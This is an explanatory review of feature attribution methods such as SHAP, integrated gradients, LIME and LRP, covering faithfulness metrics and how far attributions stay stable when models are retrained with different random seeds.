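# Faithful explanations and their stability when a model is retrained

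## What faithfulness and stability across training runs mean

A feature attribution is a list of scores for how much each part of an input, such as a word, a pixel or a table column, contributed to a model's prediction. Lenders, hospitals and public services use attributions to justify decisions to the people affected and to guide human reviewers (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, 2026). Training a model involves random choices, so a second run on the same data yields a somewhat different model, whose attributions may also differ.

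In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained two text classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number from which a computer generates the random choices in a training run. Both models classified as positive a sentence in which a film reviewer calls the film "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" but complains that its richer shadings are more coloring than substance. For the first model, the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens (words or fragments of words) consisted of "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie". For the second, it consisted of "heart", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and the two fragments of "deftly". Only "at" and "yarn" appear in both lists. Anyone reading the first list would suppose that the classifier had responded to the complaint, and anyone reading the second that it had responded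 to the praise. But for another review sentence, about "an infectious cultural fable", the two models had the same top five tokens.

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model relies on. It has retraining stability if the same input gets much the same attribution when the model is retrained with only the seed changed. If the attributions differ between runs, they may misdescribe the models, or the models may really rely on different words.

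### How explainers compute attributions

An explainer is a method that computes attributions from a trained model. The simplest explainer uses input gradients, the derivatives of the model's output with respect to each input feature. In a text model, each token enters as a vector, so its gradient is also a vector, and Zafar and colleagues use the gradient's length as the token's score.

Gradients have a known flaw, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a function of one variable. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although moving x from 0 to 2 is the whole reason the output changed. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input x′ (a black image, for instance) and adds up the gradients along the straight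 line from there to the actual input x:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so x gets a score of 2 × ½ = 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′).

SHAP takes its rule from game theory. For any subset S of the features, let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep their actual values and rows from a background dataset supply the rest. The score of feature i, its Shapley value, is the average amount by which adding i raises v, over all subsets of the other d − 1 features:

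$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

With 20 features, there are 524,288 subsets for each feature, so in practice SHAP samples them and usually samples the background rows too.

LIME also alters the input. It collects the model's predictions on many perturbed copies, fits a simple model to those predictions, and takes the scores from the simple model. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) therefore puts LIME and SHAP in one family and the gradient methods in another.

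Attention weights can also serve as importance scores in language models. They determine how much the model draws on each token when it builds its representation of the text. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights in trained classifiers and found many cases in which gradient-based rankings predicted the effect of a weight better than its size did. Scaled attention, which Li, He and colleagues (2023) use in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, multiplies each weight by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight.

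### Scoring faithfulness by deletion

Nobody knows exactly what a neural network relies on, so researchers test attributions indirectly. They delete the features that an attribution ranks highest and see how the prediction changes. The standard scores for text come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models. It separates faithful explanations from plausible ones, which look right to people but may have had no part in the model's decision.

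Comprehensiveness is the drop in the probability of the predicted label when the top-ranked tokens are removed, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop when *only* the top-ranked tokens remain, so a small drop is good. Zafar and colleagues use a simpler score. They remove tokens in order of rank until the predicted label changes and report the share removed, with a lower share being better.

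In an imaginary example, a model assigns a ten-word review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and an explainer ranks "superb" and "moving" first. Without "superb" the probability is 0.62, and without both words it is 0.35. Comprehensiveness for the top two words is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. If the two words on their own give a probability of 0.85, sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. The label flips at the second deletion, after 20% of the words are removed. A worse explainer might rank "the" and "film" first. If deleting them leaves the probability at 0.88 and keeping only them gives 0.50, comprehensiveness is 0.02 and sufficiency is 0.40. The label may then not flip until the seventh deletion, after 70% of the words are removed.

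Researchers must choose how many tokens to delete. DeYoung and colleagues avoid relying on a single cutoff by averaging scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Readers should also check the direction of the scale, since Li and colleagues subtract the sufficiency drop from one and then normalize the result, so a higher value is better.

A more serious problem is that text with words deleted is unlike anything the model saw in training. As Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out, the output may fall because the input is unfamiliar, regardless of how important the missing feature was. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), named for the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, shows how much this can inflate scores. On one dataset of medical articles, a procedure built around a detector for inputs with deleted tokens raised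 LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.16 to 0.66 and that of a *random* ranking from 0.05 to 0.65. The accuracy measure for the task stayed at 58.2.

Deletion scores are therefore more reliable for comparing several explainers on one model than for comparing several models. Even when nobody is gaming them, the scores depend a good deal on the model. On a set of film reviews, Zafar and colleagues had to remove 10% of the tokens, in the order SHAP ranked them, to change one classifier's predicted label and 19% to change another's, though the two were similarly accurate.

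### What a random seed controls

Training a network involves random choices of the initial weights, the order of the training data and, if the network uses dropout, which units to switch off at each step. One seed often controls all of these choices, but Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) gave each its own seed in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. (The Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well.) They trained pools of 100 models in which only one source of randomness varied, and further pools in which all of them did, which makes it possible to see where the differences between models come from. Software and hardware can add more randomness, as Nauta and Seifert (2023) warn in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*. Most of this additional randomness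 can be avoided, but doing so slows training somewhat.

How much a new seed can change a model depends on how much of the model starts out random. Apicella and colleagues trained from scratch, so a new initialization seed changed the starting values throughout the network. Zafar and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained encoder, the large part of a language model that turns text into vectors, with a small classification head on top. A new seed changed only the head's starting weights, and training then updated at most the last two layers of the encoder. When training updated no encoder layers, models trained with different seeds turned a sentence into the same vectors and could differ only in how the head used them.

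For this reason, fine-tuned models should vary less than models trained from scratch. The mismatched lists for the film review came from repeating only the fine-tuning. Repeating the pretraining as well would be a much harder test of stability, but far more expensive.

### Retraining stability, input stability and explainer noise

Researchers use the word "robustness" for several properties. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, surveyed definitions and found that what some researchers call robustness, others may call stability or even fidelity. They define robustness in terms of changes to the input, while Zafar and colleagues use the word for changes of seed. Nauta and Seifert call the first property "continuity" and the second "consistency".

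| Property | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining stability | The training seed, and so the model | Data, architecture, input, explainer |
| Input stability | The input, slightly | Model, explainer |
| Explainer noise | Random sampling inside the explainer | Model, input |

Input stability is how little an attribution changes when the input changes slightly and the model stays the same. A common measure divides the change in the attribution by the change in the input and takes the largest ratio among nearby inputs with the same predicted label. Agarwal and colleagues object that this measure unfairly penalizes an explainer when the model behaves differently at the two points, since a faithful attribution *should* then change. The objection is at least as strong for retraining, which changes the whole model.

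Explainer noise arises even when the model and input are fixed. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP twice on one trained credit model and one rejected loan applicant. The first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the second ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. Only the random sampling within SHAP differed between the runs. If a study retrains a model and lets SHAP draw a new sample each time, its measure of model instability will therefore include explainer noise. To separate the two sources, Hwang and colleagues use one seed for training and another for the explainer, and vary one while holding the other fixed.

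LIME also has explainer noise, as does SmoothGrad, which averages input gradients over several randomly perturbed copies of the input. Plain input gradients have none, but they still produced the two mismatched lists for the film review, so a repeatable explainer does not guarantee retraining stability.

### Measuring how far two attributions agree

Since users mostly see a short list of important features, many studies compare these lists. Top-k Jaccard is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. For the film review, two tokens are in both lists and ten are in at least one, so the value is 2/10 = 0.20. Apicella and colleagues instead divide the number of shared features by k, the length of one list, which would give 2/6 = 0.33 for the same pair. A value s on their scale has to be converted to s/(2 − s) before it can be compared with a Jaccard value.

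Some overlap occurs by chance. Suppose an input has n features and each list contains a random quarter of them. A feature has a ¼ × ¼ = 1/16 chance of being in both lists, so the lists share n/16 features on average. Together they cover n/4 + n/4 − n/16 = 7n/16 features. The Jaccard value expected by chance is therefore about (n/16)/(7n/16) = 1/7, or 0.14. For lists of the top 10% it is about 0.05, so a Jaccard value is hard to interpret without knowing k.

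Short texts need extra caution because random lists often overlap. With 24 tokens and lists of six, the exact average agreement between random lists is 0.15, and nearly half of random pairs share at least two tokens. The agreement on the film review is about what two random lists would produce.

Top-k Jaccard ignores the order within the lists and everything below the cut-off. Rank correlation uses the full ordering. Spearman's version is

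$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d_i is the difference between feature i's ranks in the two attributions and n is the number of features. It equals 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, and averages 0 for unrelated ones. If one model ranks four features A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C, every feature has moved by one place and ρ is 0.6. Top-2 Jaccard is a perfect 1 for the same pair, although the most important feature has changed. Rank correlation has its own weakness on long inputs, where a reshuffling of hundreds of unimportant words can swamp agreement on the few that matter.

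Chance agreement is also too low a baseline. Two models that share an encoder, a text and an explainer may produce similar attributions for reasons unrelated to what either learned about the task. The untrained-model baseline is meant to detect this, and retraining stability is informative to the extent that it exceeds that baseline. Zafar and colleagues take a trained classifier, replace the weights of its final layers with random ones, keep the encoder, and compare attributions before and after. For a news headline about a fall in Nokia's share price, the trained and untrained models had the same eight tokens in their top 25%, including "down" but also a comma and a full stop. A Jaccard value of 1 between two *trained* models on this headline would therefore be no evidence that training had taught them to rely on the same words.

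### Implementation invariance

One might expect a good explainer to give matching attributions for two models that behave alike. Sundararajan and colleagues made a version of this an axiom, which they called implementation invariance. If two networks give equal outputs for *all* inputs, their attributions must be identical, however different the networks are inside. Part of their reasoning was that training from different initial weights can produce different internal settings that compute the same function, and that this accidental difference should not affect the explanation.

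Input gradients and integrated gradients satisfy the axiom because derivatives depend only on the function. SHAP and SmoothGrad also satisfy it, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation do not, because they pass scores backwards through the network using finite differences instead of derivatives. The chain rule fails for finite differences, so the result depends on how the network divides up the computation.

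Zafar and colleagues based an experiment on the axiom, using pairs of retrained models. The two models in a pair gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of test inputs, depending on the dataset and encoder, and attributions were compared only where the labels agreed. Zafar and colleagues call such models almost functionally equivalent. But two classifiers can agree on every label in a test set and still assign different probabilities, have different gradients at the same point, or react differently to the partly deleted texts that SHAP and LIME rely on. The axiom does not apply to classifiers that differ in these ways, so integrated gradients can satisfy it and still give different attributions for two retrained models, and both attributions may be faithful. Even a faithful attribution therefore depends on which model training happened to produce, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026)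 treat as a separate problem in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

### Two ways to raise a faithfulness score

An explainer-side improvement uses a better explainer on the same trained models, for example SHAP in place of input gradients. Because the models don't change, any rise in agreement between seeds must come from the explainer. It may be less noisy, less sensitive to small differences between the models, or more responsive to the text than to the model. The untrained-model baseline helps detect the last of these.

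A model-side improvement changes how the model is trained, so the explainer is applied to a different model. Madsen and colleagues, for instance, train a language model with masked tokens so that deleting a word produces a familiar kind of input. Changes to training can also push separate runs towards more similar solutions, in which case their attributions would agree more even if the explainer were no better. The new training recipe might then raise both deletion scores and retraining stability without one causing the other. This matters for a 2023 claim by Li and colleagues, based on a model-side method called REGEX, that "improving faithfulness of explanations can strengthen interpretation robustness". Robustness here means agreement between models trained from different initializations.

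## How much attributions change when only the seed changes

In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) studied how random seeds affect attributions, and they knew of no earlier study that had done so. They used convolutional networks and LSTMs (networks that read a text word by word), both with an attention layer, to classify text from seven datasets, which ranged from short sentence pairs to hospital records of about 2,000 tokens. They trained each network ten times, changing only the seed, and compared the 20% of tokens that received the most attention.

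On average, 40–60% of the most important units differed between seeds. Madhyastha and Jain plotted the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the Jaccard value, so this range probably corresponds to a top-k Jaccard of 0.4 to 0.6. Two random lists of that length would average about 0.11. The networks therefore agreed much more than chance, but retraining with a different seed still changed the list substantially. Attention varied most on a set of diabetes patient records, and LSTMs were somewhat less stable than convolutional networks. Input gradients and LIME showed similar patterns, as did a check with 100 seeds.

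The study's ten networks differed in accuracy (with a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points for convolutional networks on one set of tweets), so some of the disagreement in their attributions may have been between better and worse models. The LIME results also include noise from LIME's random sampling. Later studies dealt with both problems by matching models for accuracy and using explainers without random sampling.

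### Telling two models apart by their attributions

In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) trained models on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and on 77,483 chest X-rays labelled for edema, a build-up of fluid. Between runs they changed the seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate, and they computed attributions with SHAP and integrated gradients. They found that attributions from neural networks were about 33% consistent, compared with 94% for a kernel method.

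These percentages are not shares of matching features. To compare models a and b, Watson and colleagues computed attributions from both for the same set of images. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to look at one attribution at a time and guess which model it came from. If M is the classifier's accuracy, averaged over ten rounds of cross-validation, the consistency of the pair is

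$$C = 1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|$$

and the published figures average this over pairs of models. A classifier that can only guess has an accuracy of 0.5, which gives a consistency of 1. A classifier that is always right gives a consistency of 0. The 33% for chest X-rays means that the classifier identified the model about 83% of the time.

| Model | Data | Explainer | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | MNIST | SHAP | 94% |
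| Ensemble of ten networks | MNIST | SHAP | 22% |
| Single networks (five designs) | MNIST | SHAP | 0–7% |
| Convolutional network | MNIST | Integrated gradients | 0% |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | SHAP | 33% |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | Integrated gradients | 17% |

The 33% and 94% figures come from different datasets, but the gap is even wider on MNIST, where a direct comparison is possible. However, the kernel method is a support vector machine, whose training problem has essentially one best solution, so a new seed or data order can hardly change the model. Its high figure is therefore expected, because both explanations describe nearly the same model.

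The measure also has a weakness that makes the low figures hard to interpret. Imagine that model b's attribution for every image equals model a's plus a small constant, so that both rank the pixels identically. Let the constant be one-fifth of the standard deviation of a pixel's score across images, and suppose for simplicity that pixels vary independently and follow a normal distribution. From a single pixel, the best classifier would identify the model only 54% of the time. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, however, and a linear classifier can add up the evidence from all of them. Its accuracy becomes

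$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{784}\times 0.2}{2}\right) = \Phi(2.8) \approx 0.997$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Consistency is then about 0.5%, although the rank correlation is a perfect 1. A score near zero shows that a systematic difference exists, and says little about its size.

The measure can also overstate consistency. The classifier never receives the two attributions for one image together, so it cannot detect that they disagree. If both models' attributions were random noise from the same distribution, the classifier could only guess and consistency would be 100%.

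Other evidence suggests that the differences between Watson and colleagues' networks were more than small shifts. They also calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between distributions that runs from 0 to 1, for each pair of four MNIST networks, and the values ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. On the chest X-rays, the attributions of two networks differed over the lungs and heart as well as in the background.

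Watson and colleagues found similar consistency whether they changed the seed, the data order or the dropout rate, but most scores were close to zero, which left little room for a difference to show. In 2026, Apicella and colleagues did find a difference when they measured the overlap of top-ranked features with four explainers. Varying only the initial weights produced fewer near-optimal models than other sources of randomness, but those models often had markedly different attributions. Apicella and colleagues compared only pairs that predicted the same class, and the pattern was broadly the same for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features.

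### Language models with the same accuracy

The most thorough seed studies of language models come from a group at UCLouvain in Belgium. For *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a 110-million-parameter French language model, to tell news articles from opinion pieces. They trained it 200 times on the same 8,000 articles, changing only the seed.

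The models' accuracies ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. Bogaert and colleagues selected groups of models whose accuracies did not differ significantly. One such group, the 100 models closest in accuracy, ranged from 95.0% to 95.7%. They compared attributions only for texts that all the models classified alike, and they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which has no explainer noise.

These precautions did not make the attributions agree. On one news text of 49 tokens, the correlation between the attributions of different models was 0.12 to 0.18, depending on how the group of models was selected. On another, of 51 tokens, it was 0.34 to 0.47. Choosing the 50 models with the closest accuracies gave the lowest correlation on both texts. The confidence intervals overlap, but there is no sign that matching accuracy more tightly makes the attributions more similar.

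For example, on a news item about a parliamentary motion, two of the models put most weight on punctuation, conjunctions and the first words of clauses, while a third put it on the political actors (the parties, the government and the European Union). All three classified the item correctly. A logistic regression on 19 linguistic features gave identical attributions every time, because its training always reaches the same solution, but its accuracy was only 88.9%.

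Two texts are a small sample. To study what makes some attributions more stable than others, *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, 2025), a later paper from the same group, compared 100 fully trained CamemBERT models with 100 equally accurate ones whose encoder stayed frozen. Attributions from the frozen models were clearly more stable. For a 51-word text, the top-seven word lists from all 100 frozen models contained only ten different words in total, while those from the fully trained models included most of the words in the text. This is expected, because the seed can change only the classification head in a frozen model, though some of the agreement may come from the shared encoder.

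The 2025 study introduced a new measure, the correlation between one model's attribution and the mean attribution of the others. Its values are higher than correlations between pairs of models, because averaging removes much of the variation in the mean. If attributions have equal spread and an average pairwise correlation of r, the correlation with the mean of m others is about

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r + (1-r)/m}}$$

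which approaches √r when m is large. A pairwise correlation of 0.15, typical of the first news text in the 2023 study, would become about 0.38 with 99 other models.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, used this measure to study how stability depends on the task. They fine-tuned 200 models per dataset, starting from CamemBERT for French and RoBERTa for English, and again selected equally accurate ones. Their simplest task used ten-word sentences in which only a first name revealed the class, "John" for one class and "James" for the other. Every selected model reached 100% accuracy, and the attributions were almost perfectly stable, with high scores only for the name. Shuffling the words of each sentence lowered stability slightly.

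They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that the absence of "John" was the only sign of the second class. LRP can score only words that are present, and for this class stability fell to around 0.7, equivalent to a pairwise correlation of about 0.5. That is still surprisingly high, given that no word in these texts identifies the class. The models tended to give more weight to words at the beginning and end of the sentence and near the replaced word. Attributions can therefore agree because of word position alone, so zero is too low a baseline for judging these correlations.

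Stability differed most between realistic tasks. Attributions were more stable for models that distinguished astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than for those that distinguished news from opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest this is because the scientific fields have more distinctive vocabulary, but the two datasets also differ in language and text length.

Attributions can also be highly stable because the explainer responds little to fine-tuning. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small English model, on 2,000 film-review sentences with five seeds and used attention as the attribution. The rank correlation between models averaged 0.96, and only 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs changed order in at least one of the five models. But fine-tuning had changed the weights very little, so the attention may largely reflect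 the pretrained model that all five started from.

None of these experiments retrained a large generative model or repeated the pretraining, so the correlations come from small models that started from the same pretrained weights. Bogaert and colleagues needed about four minutes for each pass through the training data, whereas CamemBERT's pretraining took 13 days. At that speed, 200 pretraining runs would take about seven years.

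### Feature rankings in 77 public datasets

The broadest evidence for tabular data comes from Caraker and colleagues, who surveyed 77 public datasets, most of them from a standard benchmark collection. On each dataset they trained 20 models with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP value on a fixed set of up to 500 rows. The seed affected the models because each tree used a random 80% of the rows and columns. Without such subsampling, boosted trees come out the same every time, as *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) also notes.

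The survey covered only pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. A pair's flip rate is the share of the 20 models that put the two features in the less common order, so it can be at most 50%. Caraker and colleagues called a dataset unstable if at least one pair had a flip rate above 10%, or at least three of the 20 models. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 77%. The share of unstable datasets was 35% among those with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

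Caraker and colleagues regard 68% as a conservative lower bound because the survey had low statistical power. The chance that three or more of 20 models will disagree with the rest is only 32% if a pair's true flip rate is exactly 10%, and 79% if it is 20%, so the survey will have missed some unstable pairs.

The estimate can also err in the other direction. A pair with a true flip rate of only 5% still has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, and one crossing is enough for the whole dataset to count. With 30 independent pairs like this, the chance that at least one crosses is 1 − 0.925³⁰, or about 90%. Real pairs are not independent, but datasets with many features still have many more chances to qualify, which probably explains part of the jump from 35% to 93%. The 68% is best read as an estimate under one definition, with errors in both directions.

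The 68% figure also counts flips between two minor features, so it doesn't mean that the *most important* feature changed in 68% of the datasets, although the paper's introduction describes it that way. In a dataset of breast tumours, the prominent features "worst perimeter" and "worst area", which have a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in 48% of comparisons. In a dataset of consumer loans, the applicant's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86 but never swapped places, because age mattered about three times as much.

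The tumour data also show that changing the test set can inflate the measured instability. When each seed came with a new split into training and test data, 37% of all feature pairs were unstable, compared with 23% when the split was fixed.

### Different reasons for the same person

Rankings over a whole dataset matter to a model's auditor, but a rejected loan applicant receives an attribution for a single decision. In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022), Brunet, Anderson and Zemel examined how such individual explanations change when a lender or insurer switches between equally good models. They call two explanations contradictory if a feature counts in the applicant's favour under one model and against them under the other.

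In an illustration with two input features, 200 small networks were trained that differed only in the seed, and the top 3% were kept, with validation accuracies between 93.3% and 93.6%. At some points these networks gave nearly the same probability, but their gradients pointed in very different directions. That two models agree on a prediction is therefore poor evidence that they agree on the reasons for it. On three datasets for credit and insurance decisions, Brunet and colleagues found that SHAP-style explanations could vary widely between models with similar overall performance, and sometimes contradicted each other.

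Caraker and colleagues later simulated a lending system with five correlated income features. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on which of 25 models the lender used. The figure depends on how they built the simulation, and real applicants may have fewer interchangeable features.

Brunet and colleagues distinguish variation between seeds from the wider Rashomon effect, in which the type of model and its settings may also change. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies one part of that wider effect by applying the same explanation method, SHAP, to different types of model, such as trees and linear models. Such results should not count as evidence about retraining, since a lender who retrains the same type of model could end up with a narrower range of models.

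Combining attributions over many inputs can make them more stable. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, divided photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans into regions, ranked the regions by attribution in each image and took the median rank over the test set. The correlations between different models' rankings were stable across seeds. The median removes variation specific to single images, which helps when auditing a model but not when explaining one patient's scan.

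### Whether the explainer or the model is responsible

An attribution can be thought of as what the model relies on plus the explainer's error. For two seeds, the observed difference is then

$$a_1 - a_2 = (r_1 - r_2) + (e_1 - e_2)$$

where a is the attribution, r is what the model relies on and e is the error. Retraining studies measure the left-hand side. They can establish how large the difference is and on which tasks it grows, but many combinations of the two terms on the right would produce the same result. Even perfect agreement could arise from two models that rely on different features and an explainer that misses the difference.

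A deterministic explainer adds no random noise to the attributions. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* therefore argues that when SHAP values for logistic regression vary, the variation must come from the models. When SHAP is computed by sampling, the explainer's noise can be checked by holding the model fixed. Caraker and colleagues did this with small neural networks and found that resampling the background data caused far fewer flips than retraining did. But a deterministic explainer can still be wrong in a way that depends on the model. LRP, for example, does not satisfy implementation invariance.

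Watson and colleagues nevertheless blamed the models for the inconsistency. They scored the quality of their explanations and found only weak correlations with consistency: 0.4 for infidelity, which measures how badly an attribution predicts the effect of changing the input, and −0.3 for sensitivity to small input changes. They reasoned that if the explanations were faithful, the inconsistency had to come from training. But whether the explanations were faithful is the point in dispute, and the correlations rest on about a dozen combinations of model, dataset and explainer. Watson and colleagues also found that the middle layers of their networks differed much more than the final layers, but networks can differ internally and still compute similar functions.

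There is evidence that both the models and the explainers contribute to the differences in attributions. In the "John" and "James" task, the models had only one useful word to rely on, and LRP found it almost every time. LRP's error must therefore have been small on that task, which makes it more plausible that models trained on harder tasks rely on different words. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), which compares ten fine-tuned models per setting, reports that different explainers give different attributions for the same model and seed, so at least some of those explainers must add a bias of their own.

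Bogaert and colleagues left the question open in 2023. They suggested that a single score per word may be too simple to describe a large language model, which could make attributions more sensitive to the seed. If they are right, a more faithful explainer should bring the attributions of the same 100 models closer together, but it could move them further apart if the models really do rely on different words.

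## Why faithful explanations of equally good models can differ

Suppose a hospital records each patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The two columns are identical once standardized. One training run produces a model that outputs the Celsius value and ignores the Fahrenheit one, and another produces a model that does the reverse. If the target is the temperature itself, both models predict it perfectly.

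For a patient whose standardized temperature is 1, a faithful attribution gives Celsius and Fahrenheit the scores (1, 0) under the first model and (0, 1) under the second. Both are correct, since changing only the Celsius entry changes the first model's output but not the second's. Yet the two attributions have no important feature in common, with a top-1 Jaccard similarity of 0 and a rank correlation of −1.

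An explainer that returns (1, 0) for every model is perfectly stable under retraining, but it is wrong about the second model. Therefore, neither faithfulness nor stability guarantees the other.

### The Rashomon set

The two temperature models belong to the same Rashomon set, which *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines as all models whose loss is within a relative tolerance ε of the best observed loss. If the best loss is 0.200 and ε is 5%, every model with a loss of up to 0.210 is in the set.

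Features do not have to be exact copies for the set to contain very different models. Take two standardized features with correlation ρ, and suppose the best linear model gives each a weight of 0.5. Moving an amount t of weight from one feature to the other changes the prediction by t times the difference between the features. The mean squared error then rises by

$$2t^2(1-\rho)$$

Moving a weight of 0.5 from one feature to the other leaves a model that uses only one of them. This adds 0.25 to the error when the features' correlation is 0.5, but only 0.01 when it is 0.98. Caraker and colleagues derive the same relationship between correlation and added error from the curvature of the loss, which becomes flat in this direction as the correlation approaches 1.

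A wide Rashomon set makes instability possible, but retraining may reach only a small part of the set. Ordinary linear regression, for example, returns the same best model every time, however many nearly equal models exist. Caraker and colleagues also added small random changes to DistilBERT's attention weights, and 88% of neighbouring token pairs became unstable, compared with 14.5% in their fine-tuning experiment. They take the 88% to represent the full Rashomon set, which is doubtful because random changes to the weights may also make a model less accurate and so put it outside the set.

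### Separating model differences from explainer error

Each attribution a is again the model's true reliance r plus the explainer's error e. Squaring the difference between two runs' attributions and averaging over pairs of runs gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|a_1-a_2\|^2=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|r_1-r_2\|^2}_{\text{model difference}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|e_1-e_2\|^2}_{\text{error difference}}+\underbrace{2\,\mathbb{E}\langle r_1-r_2,\;e_1-e_2\rangle}_{\text{cross term}}$$

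The angle brackets multiply the two differences feature by feature and add up the results. The cross term is positive if the errors exaggerate the difference between the models and negative if they hide it. For the two temperature models, different kinds of explainer error have very different effects:

| Explainer | Model difference | Error difference | Cross term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
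| Independent noise with variance 0.25 in each score | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The same error in both runs | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Exaggerates each model's distance from (0.5, 0.5) by half | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Pulls each attribution halfway to (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Returns (0.5, 0.5) for every model | 2 | 2 | −4 | 0 |

Independent noise always adds to the total, so removing it makes attributions more stable on this measure. In this example the total can fall only from 3 to 2, because the models themselves differ. If both runs had produced the Celsius model, the model difference would be 0, and removing the noise would lower the total from 1 to 0. An error that is identical in every run cancels out of the comparison, so correcting it improves faithfulness without changing stability.

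In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) derived a similar decomposition for partial dependence plots, which show a model's average prediction as one feature varies. To estimate the noise, they recompute the plot several times for each model with fresh data and measure how much it varies. This variation shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rows used for the plot, but variation between models remains however large n is. They aim to recover the true relationship in the data, so they also count a model's mistakes as error. A study of faithfulness would not, because a faithful attribution should reproduce those mistakes.

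The same approach works for SHAP. When Caraker and colleagues resampled the background rows for one fixed neural network, 11% of the 435 feature pairs in the breast tumour data changed order in more than a tenth of the runs with 50 rows, and 4% did with 200 rows. When they trained 20 networks instead, the figure was 87%. A less noisy version of SHAP could therefore have removed only a small part of the disagreement. (The 87% may also include some effect of changing the test set, since most of their experiments used a new data split for each seed.)

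Running the explainer repeatedly on the same model reveals only its random noise. Systematic errors recur in every run and are much harder to measure, because measuring them requires knowing r. Researchers can read r from the weights of a linear model, but they don't agree on how to define it for a large network. How much of the difference between two networks' explanations they attribute to the models, rather than to explainer error, therefore depends partly on the definition they choose.

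### When a more faithful explainer lowers stability

The explainer that moves attributions halfway to (0.5, 0.5) gives (0.75, 0.25) for the Celsius model and (0.25, 0.75) for the Fahrenheit model, which reduces the squared distance between them from 2 to 0.5. Correcting the explainer would restore the true scores and return the squared distance to 2, making the explanations more faithful but less stable.

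Some real explainers behave this way. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of SHAP that fill in missing features differently. Interventional SHAP, the version defined earlier, ignores any correlation between the missing features and the known ones. Observational SHAP fills in values that are typical given the known features.

If a model outputs the first of two standard normal features with correlation 0.5, and both features equal 1 for the input being explained, observational SHAP gives them credits of (0.75, 0.25). The second feature receives credit, although the model ignores it, because knowing only that feature raises the expected value of the first from 0 to 0.5. A model that outputs the second feature gets (0.25, 0.75). Interventional SHAP gives (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second. If the two features were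 identical, observational SHAP would give (0.5, 0.5) for both models, so the explanations would not show which feature each model uses.

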